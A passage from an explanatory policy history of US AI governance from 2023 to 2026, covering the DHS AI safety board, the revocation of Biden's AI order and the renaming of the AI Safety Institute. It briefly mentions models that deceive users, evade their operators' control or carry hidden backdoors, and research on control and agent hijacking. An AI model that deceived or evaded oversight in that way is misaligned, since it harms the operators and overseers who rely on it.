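All members served as "representatives", the federal term for committee members who speak for an outside group or industry. None could be special government employees, who must follow federal conflict-of-interest laws. The head of a chip company could therefore argue for the interests of chip companies without breaking any rule. Critics soon objected to this arrangement, which the department had chosen deliberately.

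### The 22 members

Mayorkas announced the first 22 members on April 26, 2024. The table sorts them by their main jobs, using the list in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024).

| Kind of member | Number | Names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads of AI, software, cloud and chip companies | 10 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Arvind Krishna (IBM), Satya Nadella (Microsoft), Shantanu Narayen (Adobe), Sundar Pichai (Alphabet), Chuck Robbins (Cisco), Adam Selipsky (Amazon Web Services), Lisa Su (AMD) |
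| Heads of other companies | 3 | Ed Bastian (Delta Air Lines), Vicki Hollub (Occidental Petroleum), Kathy Warden (Northrop Grumman) |
| Public officials | 3 | Seattle mayor Bruce Harrell, Maryland governor Wes Moore, White House science adviser Arati Prabhakar |
| Civil-rights and civil-liberties leaders | 3 | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Damon Hewitt (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), Maya Wiley (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights) |
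| Researchers | 3 | Rumman Chowdhury (Humane Intelligence), Fei-Fei Li (Stanford), Nicol Turner Lee (Brookings Institution) |

None of the 22 members was a catastrophic-risk expert. Amodei came closest. In his statement on joining, he said Anthropic had pushed for safety tests of the most advanced models. He and Altman had both signed a public statement in May 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A generous count would include both men, but they were on the board to represent companies that sold AI.

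None of the eight catastrophic-risk organizations in the original consortium had a seat on the board, and neither did RAND. Researchers and advocates concerned with discrimination had four seats. Three went to civil-rights and civil-liberties groups, and one went to Chowdhury, who had led a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter.

Given the board's subject, infrastructure operators were the least well represented group. Delta, Occidental and Northrop Grumman covered air travel, oil and defense, but no bank, hospital, railway or electric company had a seat. Harrell, Seattle's mayor, partly filled the gap because the city owns its electric and water utilities.

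### The first meeting

The board first met in early May 2024 and planned to meet quarterly. Its members discussed how AI affected the security of infrastructure, and several warned that the department's own use of AI could perpetuate implicit bias, according to The Record's *Mayorkas*. They also began planning how to guard against malicious uses of AI and unintended consequences. Mayorkas said afterward that civil rights and civil liberties were "part and parcel of safety", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*.

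Members also identified practical problems, which Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* lists as a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and a reluctance to share information within industries. The board was supposed to help with that reluctance by giving AI companies, infrastructure operators and the department a place to exchange information about security risks, and closed meetings probably made that easier.

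Mayorkas repeatedly said he wanted practical advice, not theory. The fears he mentioned in public were mostly about hostile governments, cyberattacks and deception. When reporters asked him about robocalls that had faked Biden's voice before the New Hampshire primary, he said such incidents were why the country needed the board (The Record, *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*). His department had also warned that AI could make cyberattacks on pipelines and railways larger, faster and harder to detect (Shepardson, 2024, *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board*). A large enough attack would count as mass harm, so the board's subject overlapped with the experts' concerns, but engineered pandemics were largely outside it.

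### The framework of November 2024

The board's main product was the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure, which the department published on November 14, 2024, nine days after the presidential election. The department wrote it with the board, and Mayorkas said that all 23 members at the time supported it.

The framework covers three kinds of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install them. It also ranks risks by how far the damage could spread. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarized the four levels, from lowest to highest:

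- **Asset:** a badly designed AI system damages one operator's equipment or interrupts service to a local population.
- **Sector:** the damage goes beyond one operator, as when AI systems fail at water or energy utilities, or when someone uses AI to target election infrastructure.
- **Systemic and cross-sector:** trouble spreads between industries, for example when an AI-enabled cyberattack on information technology cuts off other critical services.
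- **Nationally significant:** AI does widespread harm to safety or rights, or gives significant help to someone developing, making or using weapons, including biological and nuclear ones.

The highest level therefore includes Jeff Alstott's fear that AI would help people make biological weapons, even though nobody on the board specialized in it. It also includes widespread harm to people's rights, which is roughly what one would expect given the board's members. Loss of control does not seem to have had its own category, and a system that acted against its operators' wishes would presumably count as a design failure.

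The department then gave separate recommendations to five groups. The first three are layers of the AI supply chain, from the owners of the computers to the companies that use the finished models. The table is based on the department's announcement, which Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reprinted, and on Baker McKenzie's summary.

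| Group | Main recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet suppliers of hardware and software, control who has access, protect data centers physically, monitor for unusual activity and give people a way to report harmful activity |
| AI developers | Build in security from the start, evaluate dangerous capabilities, check that models fit "human-centric values", test for bias and vulnerabilities, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure |
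| Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep up strong cybersecurity, protect customers' data when adapting AI products, keep people in a position to oversee the systems, tell the public how they use AI, and share results with developers |
| Civil society, including universities | Help to write standards, research ways of testing AI for use in infrastructure, and inform the values behind AI systems |
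| Governments | Advance standards through law and regulation, fund basic safety research, cooperate with other countries and avoid discriminatory uses of AI |

The advice to developers would have pleased catastrophic-risk experts the most. Biden's order had left out the independent assessments that Alstott wanted. A year later, the advice suggested them, but only for models that could endanger infrastructure or its customers. Amodei praised the attention to evaluating models, testing their security and building secure internal systems, all of which his company already did. His praise was fairly mild; he called these "key areas for continued analysis and discussion".

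The framework also addressed the problems from the first meeting. It gave companies a common list of duties and covered the physical security of data centers, but it was weaker on information sharing. A voluntary guide can recommend that a power company tell an AI developer about a failure, but it cannot protect the power company from a lawsuit or bad publicity for doing so.

### What "voluntary" meant

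The framework's recommendations were voluntary, and the department could not penalize companies that ignored them. Morrison Foerster (2025) contrasted this with the European Union's AI Act, which classifies AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure as high-risk. Companies must meet strict requirements, including on risk assessment and human oversight, before putting such a system on the market. The law firm thought the department's framework was more practical than NIST's general guide to AI risk because it listed steps that particular kinds of companies could take immediately.

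Mayorkas expected board members to follow the guidelines in their own organizations and then persuade others to do the same, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. This plan was reasonable for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google could change the conditions for a very large number of customers. It was less promising for thousands of small water systems, which had no obvious counterpart on the board to follow. FedScoop's *DHS secretary hopes Trump admin will preserve agency’s AI board* reports that Mayorkas said members had already embraced the guidelines and that he had talked to individual organizations about putting them into practice. There is little public evidence of what members changed as a result.

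### Companies advising on their own oversight

Criticism of the board's membership began within days of the announcement. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's AI ethics research team, used the phrase "foxes guarding the hen house", according to *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), Creative Collaboration's repost of an Ars Technica article. The Associated Press wrote more neutrally that "corporate executives dominate" the board, in a story SecurityWeek ran as *Tech CEOs Altman, Nadella, Pichai and Others Join Government AI Safety Board*. Executives held 13 of the 22 seats.

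Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, objected in ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* that the board had no one representing open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Companies with closed models compete with free ones, so they had a reason to advise against open models "for 'safety reasons'" whether or not those models were dangerous. Thacker still thought the board could teach people a good deal about how AI systems work and help developers and infrastructure operators coordinate.

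Mayorkas said he had personally chosen the members. He wanted the main developers of such a powerful technology to take part, citing their experience and their power over how AI would develop, according to ITPro. He said he had "no hesitation" about Altman, according to FedScoop's *DHS launches safety and security board focused on AI and critical infrastructure*. His reasons explain why AI companies should have had some seats, but not why executives needed a majority or why the public should trust advice from people with so much money at stake.

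His answer about open models was even weaker. Meta, the most prominent American developer of downloadable models, had no seat. Mayorkas said he had left out social media companies because their business was not central to the board's work. That is a fair reason to exclude Facebook, but Meta's language models were as relevant to infrastructure as OpenAI's. Open models still had some support on the board from IBM, which had founded an alliance with Meta in December 2023 to promote open AI.

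The board had little opportunity to do what Thacker feared. Biden had assigned the question of models with downloadable weights to the Commerce Department, which had to consult the public and report to him. The summaries of the framework mention no recommendation against releasing such models. The closest advice is that developers take a "risk-based approach" to managing access to their models, which is harder to do once anyone can download them.

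The broader charge has more merit, because companies helped write the advice for their own conduct. Mayorkas said, as praise, that industry was "intensely engaged" in developing the framework and "very, very helpful" in making it practical. The usual danger of such an arrangement is that a regulator goes easy on the industry it regulates. Here there was no binding rule to weaken, but Baker McKenzie expected the recommendations to influence industry standards. Legislators or courts might well have later used the framework to judge what a careful AI company does.

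### How the board ended

At the framework's launch, Mayorkas said he hoped the board would persist under Trump. He had also called the framework "a living document" that would change with the industry (Boak, 2024, *Homeland Security Department releases framework for using AI in critical infrastructure*).

The AI board's members had served for just under nine months when they lost their seats on January 20, 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order. Benjamine Huffman, the acting secretary, ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" and to putting national security first, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The quoted passage did not mention AI. The memo also removed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, who were investigating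 a Chinese hack of American telephone networks.

Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, protested the mass dismissal in a January 29 letter to the new secretary, Kristi Noem (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, 2025). He accepted that every president has a right to choose advisers but called the dismissal "brash and shortsighted" and asked Noem to reinstate the members or appoint qualified replacements quickly. He defended the cyber board at length, along with panels on aviation, school safety and Great Lakes shipping, but mentioned the AI board only in an attached list.

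Huffman had dismissed the board's members, but the board still existed. Mayorkas had created it under the Homeland Security Act as well as Biden's order, so Noem could probably have kept it and appointed her own members. She abolished it instead, effective March 7, 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) cites an order Trump signed in February to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and it lists the AI board among eight bodies Noem was closing. Another was the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a much older and more general forum where officials met infrastructure operators and got their advice.

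Noem's notice did not name a successor to the AI board, and it is unclear whether the department later created one. NIST's consortium survived as the broader advisory body, but its members work on ways to measure and test AI and do not advise the homeland security secretary. The notice also did not withdraw the framework, which remained voluntary for companies.

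## The revocation of the order and the departures of early 2025

The campaign against Executive Order 14110 began about two weeks after Biden signed it. On November 14, 2023, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, part of a conservative network tied to the Koch family, filed requests for government records on Biden's use of emergency powers (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Launches FOIA Investigation of Biden Overreach on AI*, 2023). The foundation received no reply and sued on January 26, 2024, according to Americans for Prosperity (2024). The same day, the Commerce Department sent AI developers its mandatory survey. The suit sought only documents, so it could not have stopped the survey.

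### From records requests to the Republican platform

Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order on his first day back in office and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, according to The Washington Times (2024). That month Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto against regulating "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". (FLOPs are floating-point operations, the unit used in the order's computing thresholds.) He wrote that the firm would use all of its political donations to support candidates who agreed and oppose those who did not.

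Politico reported in January 2024 that Senator Ted Cruz's staff was looking for changes to the Defense Production Act that would hamper the order. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he was working with Cruz on this. The trade group NetChoice predicted "a swift rebuke from the courts". Sean Reyes of Utah led the 20 attorneys general who wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in February 2024 in response to her department's request for information, according to the Utah Attorney General.

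In July 2024 the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the order, calling it "dangerous" and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Andreessen Horowitz's founders endorsed Trump that month. In June, according to TIME, Trump had said that the "tech guys" had given him $12 million and had never done that before.

The lawyers and the politicians objected to different parts of the order. Almost all of the legal criticism was about section 4.2, the reporting duty that most resembles RAND's testimony. The platform's phrase about left-wing ideas fits the sections on equity and civil rights much better than it fits section 4.2. Only a few opponents attacked catastrophic-risk experts directly. Americans for Prosperity rejected the "doomer vision" of AI in an essay that quoted Brian Chau of the Alliance for the Future, another advocacy group, who complained of controls imposed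 because a few billionaires were "kept up at night by science fiction."

### Did Biden overreach?

The objection to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act was part of a wider complaint that he had done Congress's job. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who was working with Democrats on AI legislation, said there was no national emergency over AI. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, answered that there was, "no kidding", a national security concern.

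At the March 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute said that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order and required 136 reports, guidance documents, projects and other products. He thought it looked like legislation. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that Biden had changed the country's approach to technology while Congress was still debating what to do.

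Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress was not going to do anything. It had passed 31 laws that term, half of them to name post offices, and none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned was likely to pass. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, who joined the DHS board the next month, said Biden had used the Defense Production Act because Congress had not legislated.

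This explains why Biden wanted to act, but slowness in Congress does not give a president more legal powers. The argument works better as a reply to the Republican staff of Cruz's committee, who were reportedly holding up AI bills at the time.

Chilson's figures are also less damaging than they sound. Most of the 136 products were tasks for federal agencies, and a president can give his own agencies a lot of work. Chilson agreed that some of this work was appropriate, particularly on the government's own use of AI. He also objected that the order's definition of AI was broad enough to cover ordinary software such as insurance models. But Biden took the definition from a 2020 statute, and Trump's replacement order uses the same one.

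Even so, the legal risk was growing. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists warned in January 2024 that the Supreme Court might end *Chevron* deference, the courts' practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Court did so that June. If a company had later sued over the reporting rule, judges would have decided for themselves what the Defense Production Act allowed.

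### Censorship

According to the letter, as quoted by Fox News, the attorneys general feared that officials would use control over AI for "political ends", such as censoring a model's answers in the name of fighting disinformation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that officials who had a company's test results could privately pressure it to change its model, even without any formal power to censor. Americans for Prosperity compared this to *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials who pressed social media companies to take down posts. It thought the danger was greater with AI because a post at least appears before anyone removes it, while a model might never produce the text.

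Turner Lee replied that the critics were confusing surveillance with holding developers accountable for high-stakes systems. The order's text mostly supports her. Section 4.2 gave no official the power to change a model's answers, and the tests it singled out were about weapons, hacking and self-replication. The critics' concern had some basis, since the order's definition of red-teaming included looking for discriminatory outputs, and the Bureau of Industry and Security later proposed open-ended questions. Private pressure was therefore possible, but the critics' examples came from social media.

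Trump's January 2025 order kept the government involved in the argument about what models should say. It calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias", though it puts no duty on companies. Amba Kak, who co-directed the AI Now Institute and had advised the Federal Trade Commission, criticized the Republican platform's promise of AI rooted in "human flourishing". She told TIME it was a subtle retreat from human rights and civil liberties, which are better defined.

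### Protection for large companies

Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's partner, warned in Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Their firm's manifesto for startups, *The Little Tech Agenda*, makes the general argument that large companies, once startups themselves, use their political connections to get regulations that new competitors cannot afford to follow.

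This does happen in some industries, but the reporting duty was a poor example. Section 4.2 required owners of the largest supercomputers only to report them, although Fortune described the order as regulating who could operate them. Nobody needed permission to build a cluster or train a model. The proposed reporting rule would have covered very few companies, and any startup able to cross the threshold would already have been extremely rich.

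NetChoice's position is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Its vice president, Carl Szabo, welcomed the repeal, even though its members included Google, Meta and Amazon, three of the companies that should have gained most from such a cartel. Szabo said the order burdened "small businesses". That is doubtful for section 4.2 but more plausible for the guidance and rules other agencies were writing.

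The argument would have become stronger as more models crossed the threshold, because some of their developers would presumably have been much smaller than Google. The defenders' best answer was that the Commerce Department could raise the threshold, but nothing required it to.

### Harm to innovation

Thierer credited American success in software to the decision by Congress and the Clinton administration in the 1990s to let companies launch digital products without first getting permission. By his count, 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American. He said Biden's order treated AI services as guilty until proven innocent. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, feared the order would drive developers abroad and help China catch up.

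Connolly quoted Rumman Chowdhury, who had told an earlier hearing that "brakes help you drive faster", meaning that people adopt a technology more readily if they trust it. Both sides argued from analogy, because the order was less than five months old. The direct burden of section 4.2 was a small amount of paperwork. Some of the fear came from a misreading. Huddleston said that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming", but the order had them report their own tests.

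Mace's worry about hackers was more practical. Hackers had broken into Raimondo's email the year before, and her department would now be collecting details of the most advanced models. Turner Lee said she trusted the department to protect the information but did not explain how. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service warned that Trump's Executive Order 14409 could also make federal systems a target by concentrating sensitive details about models in them.

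Defenders of the order also claimed public support. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told TIME that safety was a bipartisan issue. In a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the question did not mention the order, and people who favor caution in general may still dislike a particular rule. Ami Fields-Meyer, who had worked on the order at the White House, said it should worry every American if the Trump campaign thought that national security safeguards were radical liberal ideas.

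### The two orders of January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists it between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025) later put the number of directives on the list at 78. The opening section of Executive Order 14148 criticizes diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

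Trump told the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to review all actions agencies had taken under the 78 directives and to rescind, replace or amend those actions as appropriate.

Three days later, Trump ordered a separate review for AI. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) assigned it to his science adviser, his national security adviser and a new special adviser for AI and crypto, David Sacks. Arati Prabhakar and Jake Sullivan had held the first two posts under Biden, and both had attended Bruce Reed's meetings on Executive Order 14110. The reviewers were to look for any action that might obstruct a new policy of sustaining and enhancing America's "global AI dominance".

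Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the actions that the reviewers identified, "or propose" doing so. The last option was necessary because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and take comments before it can cancel a final regulation. In the meantime, agencies were to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed.

The first section of Executive Order 14179 says that the order "revokes certain existing AI policies", but the rest of the order doesn't revoke any. It also does not name the policies that were holding AI back, as the Associated Press pointed out in a story carried by Fortune (2025). It does name two Office of Management and Budget memos on how agencies use and buy AI, and it gave the office 60 days to revise them. An action plan was due within 180 days, and Trump published one that July.

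### What ended and what survived

The fate of each part of Biden's program depended mainly on its legal basis.

| Part of the program | What it rested on | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfinished tasks and deadlines for agencies | The 2023 order | Ended on January 20, 2025 |
| The instruction to collect reports from AI developers | The 2023 order, using the Defense Production Act | Ended on January 20, 2025, though the act still applied |
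| The proposed quarterly reporting rule | The same | Lapsed without a final version |
| Memos on agencies' use and purchase of AI | The budget office's authority over agencies | Stayed in force pending revision, due by March 24, 2025 |
| A final rule against discrimination by AI in health programs | Federal health law | Survived the revocation but was subject to review |
| The October 2024 national security memorandum | A separate presidential directive | Went under review, with recommendations due by March 6, 2025 |
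| The national emergency over cyberattacks | A 2015 executive order | Continued |
| The institute and its agreements with developers | The Commerce Department's and NIST's own powers | Continued |

The health rule, one of the order's early results according to Defense One (2024), came from the part of the order that mattered most to researchers on bias. Catastrophic-risk experts cared most about the reporting rule, which was still a proposal and could be dropped without new rulemaking. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had finished the rule before the election, Trump's officials would have had to go through a public process to remove it, and companies might have had to keep reporting for months.

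Trump had to notify Congress that he had revoked Biden's order because it had amended the 2015 order declaring the cyberattack emergency. In the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), a letter dated March 17, he wrote that the emergency "remains in effect". Biden had relied on the emergency for his planned rules on foreign customers of American cloud companies, so a later president who wanted such rules would not need to declare a new emergency.

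The national security memorandum mattered more to the institute than the revoked order did, because it named the institute as the main federal contact for voluntary testing. Executive Order 14148 left the memorandum in force but required the national security adviser to review all Biden-era national security memoranda for harm to security and "American values". The institute could therefore continue testing, but for some weeks nobody outside the White House could be sure it would keep this role.

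NIST's other AI work had a firmer legal basis because Congress had passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs key science agencies' work on AI (House Science Committee, 2026). Both of Trump's January orders also contain a clause preserving the authority that the law gives to agencies.

Trump at first kept Executive Order 14141, which Biden had signed on January 14, 2025, on building AI data centers and their power supply. He revoked it on July 23, according to the notes to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The list of Biden orders that Trump revoked in January included one signed two days after the data center order, so his staff had probably seen the data center order and chosen to keep it. This suggests that in January they objected to the contents of Executive Order 14110, and not simply to any AI policy Biden had signed.

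The Congressional Research Service found that Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, contains tasks similar to those in Biden's revoked order. Under the new order, the government requests up to 30 days' access to developers' most capable models before the developers share them with trusted partners, but companies can refuse. The right to refuse meets the objection about compulsion, but the research service pointed out that the government may learn nothing about a developer that declines.

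### The people who left

Biden's White House appointees left with him, including Reed, Prabhakar and Buchanan, who had done much of the work on AI policy. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, Buchanan said that his colleagues had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after they left office, and that the next team would have to deal with it. By then the new administration had revoked the order, which was part of that foundation, in its first week in office. The order had been in force for less than 15 months.

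Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, left in February 2025, a year after Raimondo appointed her from Biden's White House. Her departure left the institute without its most senior advocate while its staff were expecting to be fired. Paul Christiano also left, but the date is not public.

The same month, the institute was "left out" of an international AI summit in Paris, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*. The article, which predates the institute's renaming in June, does not say who made the decision or why. This was a sharp reversal, because Raimondo had used the first two summits to announce the institute and then its international network, which had met in San Francisco less than three months before Paris. Foreign governments could reasonably conclude that the Trump administration did not want the institute to represent it,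 at least for the time being.

### Layoffs at NIST

NIST fired 73 probationary employees in the first week of March 2025, according to Axios' *Science and tech agency cuts spark industry pushback*. Probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a job, are much easier to dismiss than other federal staff. Axios did not report how many of the 73 worked on AI or at the institute.

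AI specialists were more likely than most federal employees to be on probation in 2025, because Biden's hiring campaign had brought many of them into government the year before. The institute was only 16 months old, so anyone it had hired from outside NIST was fairly new. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, had fired 170 people in February, many of them experts in AI and computer science. About half got their jobs back in the week of the NIST firings, after a federal judge told the government's personnel office to withdraw its directive to dismiss probationary staff.

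The administration planned larger cuts. Agencies had until the end of the following week to send the White House proposals for layoffs and for positions to eliminate. Trump also proposed a smaller budget for NIST. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency made many of the cuts, which the administration said targeted waste and were needed to reduce the national debt.

The institute itself remained largely intact. Axios later reported that it had narrowly avoided major cuts by Musk's department, but did not explain how.

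### Letters to the new administration

On March 10, 2025, eight technology and advocacy groups warned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that shrinking NIST or ending its AI programs would hurt the American AI industry's ability to lead. They also reminded him that NIST had started its AI work under Trump. The signers included the Software & Information Industry Association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, according to MeriTalk.

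Some of the groups that signed the letter had opposed Biden's policies. TechNet had argued that the order could stifle innovation, and the Center for Data Innovation had criticized the computing thresholds in the proposed reporting rule. They objected to compulsory reporting but valued NIST's voluntary standards, which make it easier for companies to sell the same product to many customers and countries. In the letter, the groups offered Lutnick a "reshaped approach" that would tie NIST's expertise to security and economic goals. The published passages do not mention the institute or catastrophic risk.

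Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the joint letter, had made a more direct appeal the week before, writing to Lutnick and Sacks in support of NIST, the AI Safety Institute and the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers access to computing power. The Federation of American Scientists and 16 other organizations wrote separately to the White House budget office, asking it to keep requiring agencies to publish lists of how they use AI. These lists had also begun under Trump, in 2020, and Russell Vought, who was now running the budget office again, had signed the guidance for them. In December 2024 they covered more than 1,700 uses.

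It is unclear whether the letters saved anyone's job. They reached Lutnick after NIST had fired the 73 employees but before the deadline for the larger layoff plans, so they could have affected the second round. They did show him that he could keep NIST's AI work without fighting the industry, as long as the work stayed voluntary.

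## How the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Lutnick kept the institute but gave it a new name and mission statement. Two sources told Axios that the administration at first planned to call it the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including its work abroad.

On June 3, 2025, Lutnick announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The "S" in the office's initials now stood for "standards" instead of "safety". Someone in the administration had evidently been willing to keep "safety" shortly before, but it is not publicly known who removed it or why.

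Lutnick said that for too long "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This was an odd description of an institute that tested models by agreement, published voluntary guidance and had no power to censor or regulate. The rest of the announcement was much milder. The center would stay inside NIST, continue to test AI systems and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had proposed the reporting rule under Biden.

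Later that month, NIST (2025) described the change in nearly the same words on a slide for its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers. Both documents describe "plans" to reform the institute, but the new mission statement was already complete.

### The two missions compared

The table compares what the Commerce Department asked of the institute in 2023 and 2024 with the six tasks it gave the center in June 2025.

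| Subject | The institute | The center | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Evaluate the most advanced models | Lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security | Kept, with a narrower focus |
| Agreements | Voluntary, with Anthropic and OpenAI | Voluntary, with developers and outside evaluators | Kept |
| Guidance | Voluntary guidance on AI safety and misuse | Voluntary guidance on AI security, and help for industry with standards | Kept, with "security" in place of "safety" |
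| Other agencies | Joint testing taskforce | Coordination with security agencies and the White House science office | Kept |
| Risks | "Known impacts" as well as emerging risks | "Demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Foreign AI | No separate task | Assess adversaries' models, their security flaws, the use of foreign AI and the state of competition | Added |
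| Foreign governments | Align tests, guidance and standards | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and seek dominance in standards | Mostly replaced |
| AI-generated content | Develop standards for authenticating it | Nothing | Dropped |
| Civil-society groups | A senior adviser to bring in their views | Nothing | Dropped |

The phrase "demonstrable risks" is the main restriction on what the center tests, and its meaning is unclear. The examples make more sense if a risk counts as demonstrable when testers can show the relevant ability in an experiment, for instance by having a model find a software flaw or troubleshoot work on a virus. Biosecurity would be a strange example if the phrase covered only harms that have already happened, because nobody is known to have caused a pandemic with AI's help. If experiments are enough, the center could also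 test whether a model deceives its users or evades their control, since researchers can set up situations in which it has the chance. The words "such as" also leave room for these tests. But the office is small and will probably spend its money on the subjects in its instructions first.

Nuclear and radiological weapons were in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model but are not among the center's examples. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the Energy Department was already responsible for building tools to evaluate nuclear threats. An office that leads only unclassified tests would also be badly placed to judge whether a model's advice on building a bomb was correct.

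The center's international role has changed more. Mark Latonero's job at the institute had been to make American tests and guidance compatible with those of other countries. The center still needs this cooperation, but it must also represent American interests against foreign rules. A foreign testing body might hesitate to share its methods with an office campaigning against its government's AI laws. This has not been a serious problem with Britain, whose institute tests models without regulating them and has continued to work with the center.

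Tracking which countries use foreign AI and who is ahead is closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing. The work on adversaries' models overlaps more with the experts' concerns, because it covers backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior". Researchers can use some of the same methods to look for instructions hidden by a foreign developer and for aims that nobody intended.

### The tasks in the AI Action Plan

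In July 2025, the White House added to these duties in its AI Action Plan. Some of the plan's assignments repeated the June statement, such as working with developers to test advanced models for national security risks. But the plan covered more types of weapons, naming radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons along with chemical and biological ones. The White House also told the center to look for weaknesses that could arise from using adversaries' AI in critical infrastructure, and to work with research institutions to build and update a set of national security tests.

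The center was also to help other agencies evaluate the AI they use, partly through meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations. According to NIST, the center has since made an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI. This routine work gives the center some influence over companies that want federal customers.

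For catastrophic-risk experts, the most interesting task was probably a research program led by DARPA, with the center and the National Science Foundation as partners. It covered interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness against attack, which are all central topics in research on loss of control. The White House argued that the program was needed because the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior it cannot predict. An alignment researcher would agree, but would also worry about much larger consequences.

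The plan also called for adding AI to the standards and procedures that organizations use to respond to security incidents. In November 2026 NIST announced the center's key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. Most models have no public users at that stage, so the practices probably cover theft, accidents and the models' own behavior. This work goes beyond the narrowest reading of the 2025 mandate.

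### A new label or a new purpose

In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the center's work on testing and security vulnerabilities, and said lawmakers now had to give it enough money and authority. In March, his group had asked Lutnick to support the institute, so it had a reason to present the outcome as a success.

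Carvao (2025), by contrast, wrote in an opinion piece that the renaming marked a shift from a vision of AI governance based on "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" to one that put innovation, speed and global competitiveness first.

Carson is mostly right about the technical work. The four subjects marked "kept" in the table include nearly everything the institute had done with AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI would have noticed little difference in June 2025, because their agreements remained in place and the tests remained voluntary. The mandate has also been stable since then. NIST's mission page lists the same six tasks as the June 2025 statement, and the main edits replace "AI" with "SI" (for "super intelligence") and mentions of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

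Carvao's description of the old vision fits Biden's executive order better than it fits the institute. The institute mainly tested what models could do at the time, and it shared most of its results with developers in confidence, which limited its public accountability. But the new mission adds duties, some of which directly serve American companies. If a foreign government proposed a sensible safety rule that was expensive for American developers, Latonero would have been expected to look for common ground. A successor at the center could read the mandate as an instruction to oppose the rule.

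The evidence on staff is weaker but mostly suggests that they stayed. Elizabeth Kelly left four months before the renaming, so the renaming cannot have caused her departure. The center kept using the institute's testing software and developing its agent-hijacking experiments, which would have been difficult if most of the technical staff had left, although new employees could have inherited the software.

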